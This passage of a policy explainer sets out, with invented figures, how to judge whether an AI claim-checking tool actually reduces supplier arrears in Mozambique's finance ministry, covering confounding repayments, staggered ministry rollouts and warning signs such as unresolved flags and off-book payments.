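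In this record, the government found it easier to create an office or pass a law than to change what officials do every week. The same could happen with AI. The ministry may well buy a tool before 2030, so evidence that officials use it is a better sign that the plan is being carried out than the purchase itself.

### A fall in arrears with another cause

Suppose the ministry introduces a tool for checking supplier claims, and arrears then fall from 40 billion to 28 billion meticais in a year. The minister could truthfully say that arrears fell by 30 per cent after the ministry introduced the tool. The figures that make up the total (all invented) are more informative.

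| Billion meticais | Year before the tool | First year with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills at the start | 40 | 40 |
| New unpaid bills | +7 | +6 |
| Ordinary repayments | −7 | −7 |
| One-off repayment | 0 | −9 |
| False or duplicate claims rejected | 0 | −2 |
| Unpaid bills at the end | 40 | 28 |

The one-off repayment accounts for nine of the 12 billion. The tool could have caused at most the other three billion, and probably caused less. Inspectors might have rejected some of the false claims without the tool, and offices may have left fewer new bills unpaid because they had less money for orders.

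Something similar could soon happen in reality. The government plans to convert 20.7 billion meticais of supplier debt into treasury bonds. That would remove about a quarter of the 81.3 billion total from October 2026, although the state would still owe the money. Arrears could also rise if inspectors do their work well and confirm claims that e-SISTAFE had never recorded. The ministry should therefore publish each line of such a table every year, along with the total.

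### Comparing ministries that start at different times

A better test is to give the tool to one ministry a year before another. In this invented example, the education ministry starts using it in January 2029 and the agriculture ministry in January 2030. The table gives the share of each ministry's new bills that are still unpaid after 90 days. Repaying old debts does not directly change this measure.

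| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| Agriculture | 24% | 19% | 15% |

Education's share fell by eight percentage points in 2029, when it had the tool. Agriculture's fell by five without it, perhaps because the treasury had more cash that year. If education's share would have fallen by five points without the tool, the tool accounts for the other three. In 2030 agriculture got the tool and its share fell by four points, while education's fell by one. The difference is again three points, which makes coincidence less likely.

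This calculation works only if the two ministries would otherwise have changed by about the same amount. A reader can check whether they did in the years before 2029. The ministry should also draw lots to decide who goes first, because a well-run ministry that volunteers may already be improving. Health would be a particularly bad choice for this comparison, because the government has promised to give priority to small suppliers in health and defence when it repays old debts. It may give them priority on new bills too.

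Two ministries are also too few to show the tool's effect, because one late donor payment to agriculture could produce a three-point gap between them. Introducing the tool in dozens of districts at different times would give much stronger evidence.

Unpaid bills can also mislead as a measure because the treasury pays everyone from the same cash. If the tool holds up education's payments, agriculture's suppliers may get their money sooner. Inspectors could avoid this by checking a random sample of payments in both groups and comparing how many are irregular.

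### Signs of failure

A growing backlog of undecided flags is the clearest sign that officials are ignoring a tool. If a tool produces 1,000 flags in a month and officials have decided only 300 of them a month later, the ministry could still report 1,000 "detected" irregularities. It should therefore publish how many flags officials confirmed, rejected and left open. Confirming or rejecting nearly every flag within seconds is also a bad sign.

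Offices may also respond to a strict tool by moving payments outside the records it checks. They could ask suppliers to wait for payment without recording a commitment, or pay from a bank account outside the treasury's. Irregular payments in e-SISTAFE would then fall while the same fraud continued elsewhere. The 2021 PEFA assessment already gave a below-basic grade for government revenue and spending outside the financial reports. A rise in late claims from suppliers or in the "unidentified expenditure" that the IMF calculates could be a sign that payments are being moved.

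Governments sometimes stop publishing figures they used to report. Mozambique's budget reports for 2022, 2023 and 2024 each had a section on the Basic Social Subsidy Programme, which supports poor households, with a table of state spending. According to Boene, the programme spent only about 5 per cent of its budget in 2024, and the report for 2025 then left the section out. Boene acknowledges that the figures may be in an annex. If the ministry starts publishing results for an AI tool, readers should compare each report with the previous one and ask about any missing tables.

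Asking the finance ministry for its flag figures and test results may be difficult, because Mozambique scored zero in the Open Budget Survey for public participation in both carrying out and auditing the budget. Essinalo proposes a permanent public forum on budget spending, established by law. It would be modelled on a health forum of civil society groups, professional bodies, companies and journalists that the health minister created in 2025, though a later minister could abolish that one. The budget forum could ask for the figures and results twice a year.
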